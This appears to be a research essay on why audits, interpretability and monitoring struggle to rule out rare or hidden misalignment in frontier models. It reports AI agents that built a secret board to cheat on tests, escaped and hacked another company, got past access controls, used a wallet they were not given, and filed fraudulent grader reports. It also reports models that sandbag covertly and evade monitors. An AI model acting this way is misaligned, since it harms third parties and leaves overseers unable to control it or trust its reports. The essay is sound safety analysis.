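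In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" for version 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

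### What the internal evidence can show

Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audit of the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 1 means the state was absent from the readouts, while 6 or more means the readouts connected it to a concrete choice the model made.

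One of these states is evaluation awareness, in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

The readouts concern single transcripts, but the published 43% is an aggregate and depends on the scenarios in the audit. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Discarding the affected transcripts would be a small loss. If an audit found no failures in 10,000 transcripts, 5,700 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 5.3 in 10,000.

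It could be much worse if the awareness is unevenly spread across scenarios. The scenarios that give a model a real opportunity to do damage may be the ones that look staged. If the model recognised all of those as tests, the audit would contain no useful test of deceptive alignment, even if many other transcripts remained. An auditor also can't assume that the other 57% were free of awareness, because scores from 2 to 5 include weak signs of it.

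The internal evidence has been more useful for explaining misbehaviour already observed. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. For Mythos Preview, the tools detected signs of rule-breaking and concealment even where the model's written reasoning contained none. This is good evidence that the tools can detect a mechanism while it is active, but they have the same limit as the sleeper-agent probes, which detected a trigger only when the prompt contained it.

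Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This kind of monitoring can support claims about individual inputs, but a claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would need something closer to full understanding.

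### OpenAI's reliance on monitoring

OpenAI describes the alignment of its GPT-6 Astra model as the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It runs a misalignment monitor on all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment. This monitoring does not require anyone to sample a trigger in advance. If a real request contains a trigger and the model acts on it through tools, the monitor processes that request, and catching the harm depends on whether the monitor detects it.

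OpenAI makes a cautious claim about individual inputs for its monitoring system. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says the system reviews a model's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation, but can miss issues or flag legitimate activity. Because the review is asynchronous, a quick harmful action might be over before the monitor reacts.

The written reasoning that the monitor reads is also becoming less reliable evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI therefore does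 not claim that Astra is free of hidden underperformance.

One tester from the evaluation non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI describes the monitoring of Astra's external use as parallel to its internal setup, so the two could easily share weaknesses.

| Claim | Closest meaning of "ruled out" | What it depends on |
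|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: Mythos Preview has no unknown risky propensities | Absence | The chance that the assessment would have found a rare mechanism |
| Anthropic, August: unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Absence, with a probability in words | Misalignment being common enough to show in tests |
| Anthropic, August: expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Rate | How often a trigger appears where it could do damage |
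| OpenAI: a monitor covers all of Astra's tool use | Per-input | The share of harmful actions the monitor catches in time |

Some developers state less than this. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* says that Meta's report on its Muse Spark model combines the evidence into an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk, and that it does this notably better than the cards for xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

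### The incidents OpenAI published

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later set up a page disclosing cases in which its models had misbehaved. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

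In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete its task. In both cases, the model's written reasoning had included doubts about whether it should be doing this.

The cases came to light in different ways, often late. Before the Hugging Face hack, models taking a cybersecurity test had set up a secret message board to exchange ideas for cheating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. The models used the board throughout May and June and eventually reached the internet. Staff found the escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents broke out again two days later. OpenAI shut them down only after they had attacked Hugging Face.

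In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

In several of these cases, the behaviour occurred during tests before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI published six cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. All six arose in training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

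A behaviour can occur in a test without affecting the score. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses incorrect and others correct, so it didn't consistently penalise the intrusion. A failure rate based on those marks would have been too low, and running more tests with the same grader wouldn't have corrected it. In the October case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

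Anthropic had somewhat more warning of its own models' cybersecurity incidents, because its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the behaviour. Forecasting methods need near misses like these. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

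Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is useful evidence about customers' exposure to that failure, but weak evidence about unknown failures, because OpenAI knew what the safeguards had to stop when it ran the tests.

The 19 incidents can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many agent runs they came from. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 for a million runs and 1 in 53 million for a billion. The count is also a minimum, since OpenAI kept discovering old cases. Counts can't be compared between companies either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but those numbers depend heavily on how much each company chose to publish.

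Legal duties may improve the count of incidents, but providers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two (Fortune, 2026).

One confirmed case of a behaviour is enough to refute the claim that a model lacks it, even if we don't know how often the behaviour occurs, and however good the model's average score was.

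Some failures will probably always appear first in use. Sheahan (2026) made this point at OpenAI in January, in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, and described using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses. That should work well when users notice something wrong. It would probably miss a hidden security flaw inserted by a coding assistant, because the engineer would respond as if nothing were wrong.

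### Good averages in narrow contexts

Further training may improve a model's scores without changing how it behaves in the situations that matter. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Suppose a developer's test set is 95% ordinary conversation and 5% agent work, and the model misbehaves on 2% of each. Training reduces the rate in conversation to 0.02% but has no effect on agent work. The average falls about 17-fold, from 2% to 0.12%, but people who use the model only as an agent see no improvement. If half of real use is agent work, the real failure rate is about 1%, more than eight times the test average.

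Publishing a separate rate for each context would expose this problem if the developer knew which contexts to separate, but a rare trigger is a context that no one has listed.

Lindsey's observation also weakens the common inference that a model which behaves well on nearly all tests must have good values that will guide it in untested situations. If training can produce good behaviour in one context and leave another untouched, the model's behaviour in tested and untested situations may have different causes. Its average test result is then good evidence about the contexts tested, but weak evidence about others.

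### Whether interpretability could become the test

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he wanted something like a brain scan for models, with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He expected developers to use such tests when assessing their most capable models. He cited as encouraging an audit in which teams looked for a problem that colleagues had planted in a model. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

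Developers train models on their behaviour, so good behaviour is partly a product of the training and makes a poor independent test. Internal evidence could be a better test, as long as nobody trains the model to look good on it. But Anthropic could reach its target without showing whether a model has rare dangerous mechanisms. If a scan detected 95% of problems, the remaining 5% could be the ones that leave no trace until a trigger appears.

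Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was much more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that no current approach offers high reliability, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behaviour. Tools for reading a model's activations leave part of those activations unexplained, and researchers seldom have a known right answer to check their interpretations against. It is particularly hard to show that a model has no deception, because someone who finds none can't easily tell whether the tools missed it.

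Nanda still regarded interpretability as one useful layer among several. In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress empirically. Anthropic's team made a similar shift over the following year.

The two positions overlap, since a tool that finds most problems can still be unreliable for the rest. They differ over how reliable the tools could eventually become. Planting mechanisms in models and counting how many the tools miss would partly answer Nanda's point about absence, but the tools might miss a different share of the mechanisms that arise naturally. ARC's weight-based estimates would not require recognising deception, but they don't yet work for language models.

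The evidence so far favours Nanda's view of claims that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because a search can miss a well-hidden backdoor or an inactive trigger and leave the searcher with no reason to doubt the result.

### Adding up imperfect checks

A safety case may be adequate even if no single method is reliable. Nanda's layered approach and OpenAI's combination of alignment training and monitoring both rest on this idea. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous mechanisms and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%.

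Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose 5% of dangerous mechanisms are invisible to both checks, perhaps because they do nothing until a trigger appears. Each check still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 5.3%, and adding more checks with the same blind spot hardly helps:

| Number of checks, each missing 10% | Independent misses | 1% invisible to all | 5% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
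| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

A developer might start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, then run two checks that both find nothing. If the checks' misses were independent, the developer could lower that estimate to about 0.1%. With the 5% blind spot, it would fall only to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the checks never raise false alarms.

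Several auditing methods can all miss the same rare trigger. Suppose an auditor runs a probe, a feature dictionary and a behavioural test on the same million prompts, and the trigger appears in one prompt in a billion. If the mechanism leaves no trace on prompts without the trigger, there is a 99.9% chance that all three methods miss it because the trigger is not in the sample. Giving each method its own million prompts would lower this chance only to 99.7%.

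In its August argument, Anthropic also combines several lines of evidence to conclude that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It judges such misalignment unlikely based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment, and somewhat unlikely based on experiments with deliberately adversarial training and on the particular training process used.

To see what the combination could be worth, let "unlikely" mean 10% and "somewhat unlikely" mean 30%, each starting from even odds. If the four lines are independent, we can multiply their odds:

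1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 ≈ 1/441

That is a probability of about 0.2%. But experience with earlier models is reassuring partly because assessments of those models found nothing severe, and the new model's assessment probably uses many of the same methods. If we count these two lines of evidence as one, the probability rises to about 2%. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure, though they differ by a factor of ten.

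Checks are more likely to fail independently when they work in different ways. For instance, restricting what an agent can access limits the damage from a mechanism that every detector has missed. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from context-dependent misalignment "likely" to be mitigated, but considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. A plausible reason is that a mechanism active on very few inputs leaves most copies of the model working normally, including any that monitor the others.

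That advantage disappears if misbehaviour spreads between copies, a danger that Redwood Research wants risk reports to address. OpenAI's agents used a message board to exchange ideas for cheating, so one agent's discovery could influence many others. Through such spread, a trigger that reaches one copy in a billion could affect many more, and a developer who assumed that copies fail independently would underestimate the chance that many fail at once.
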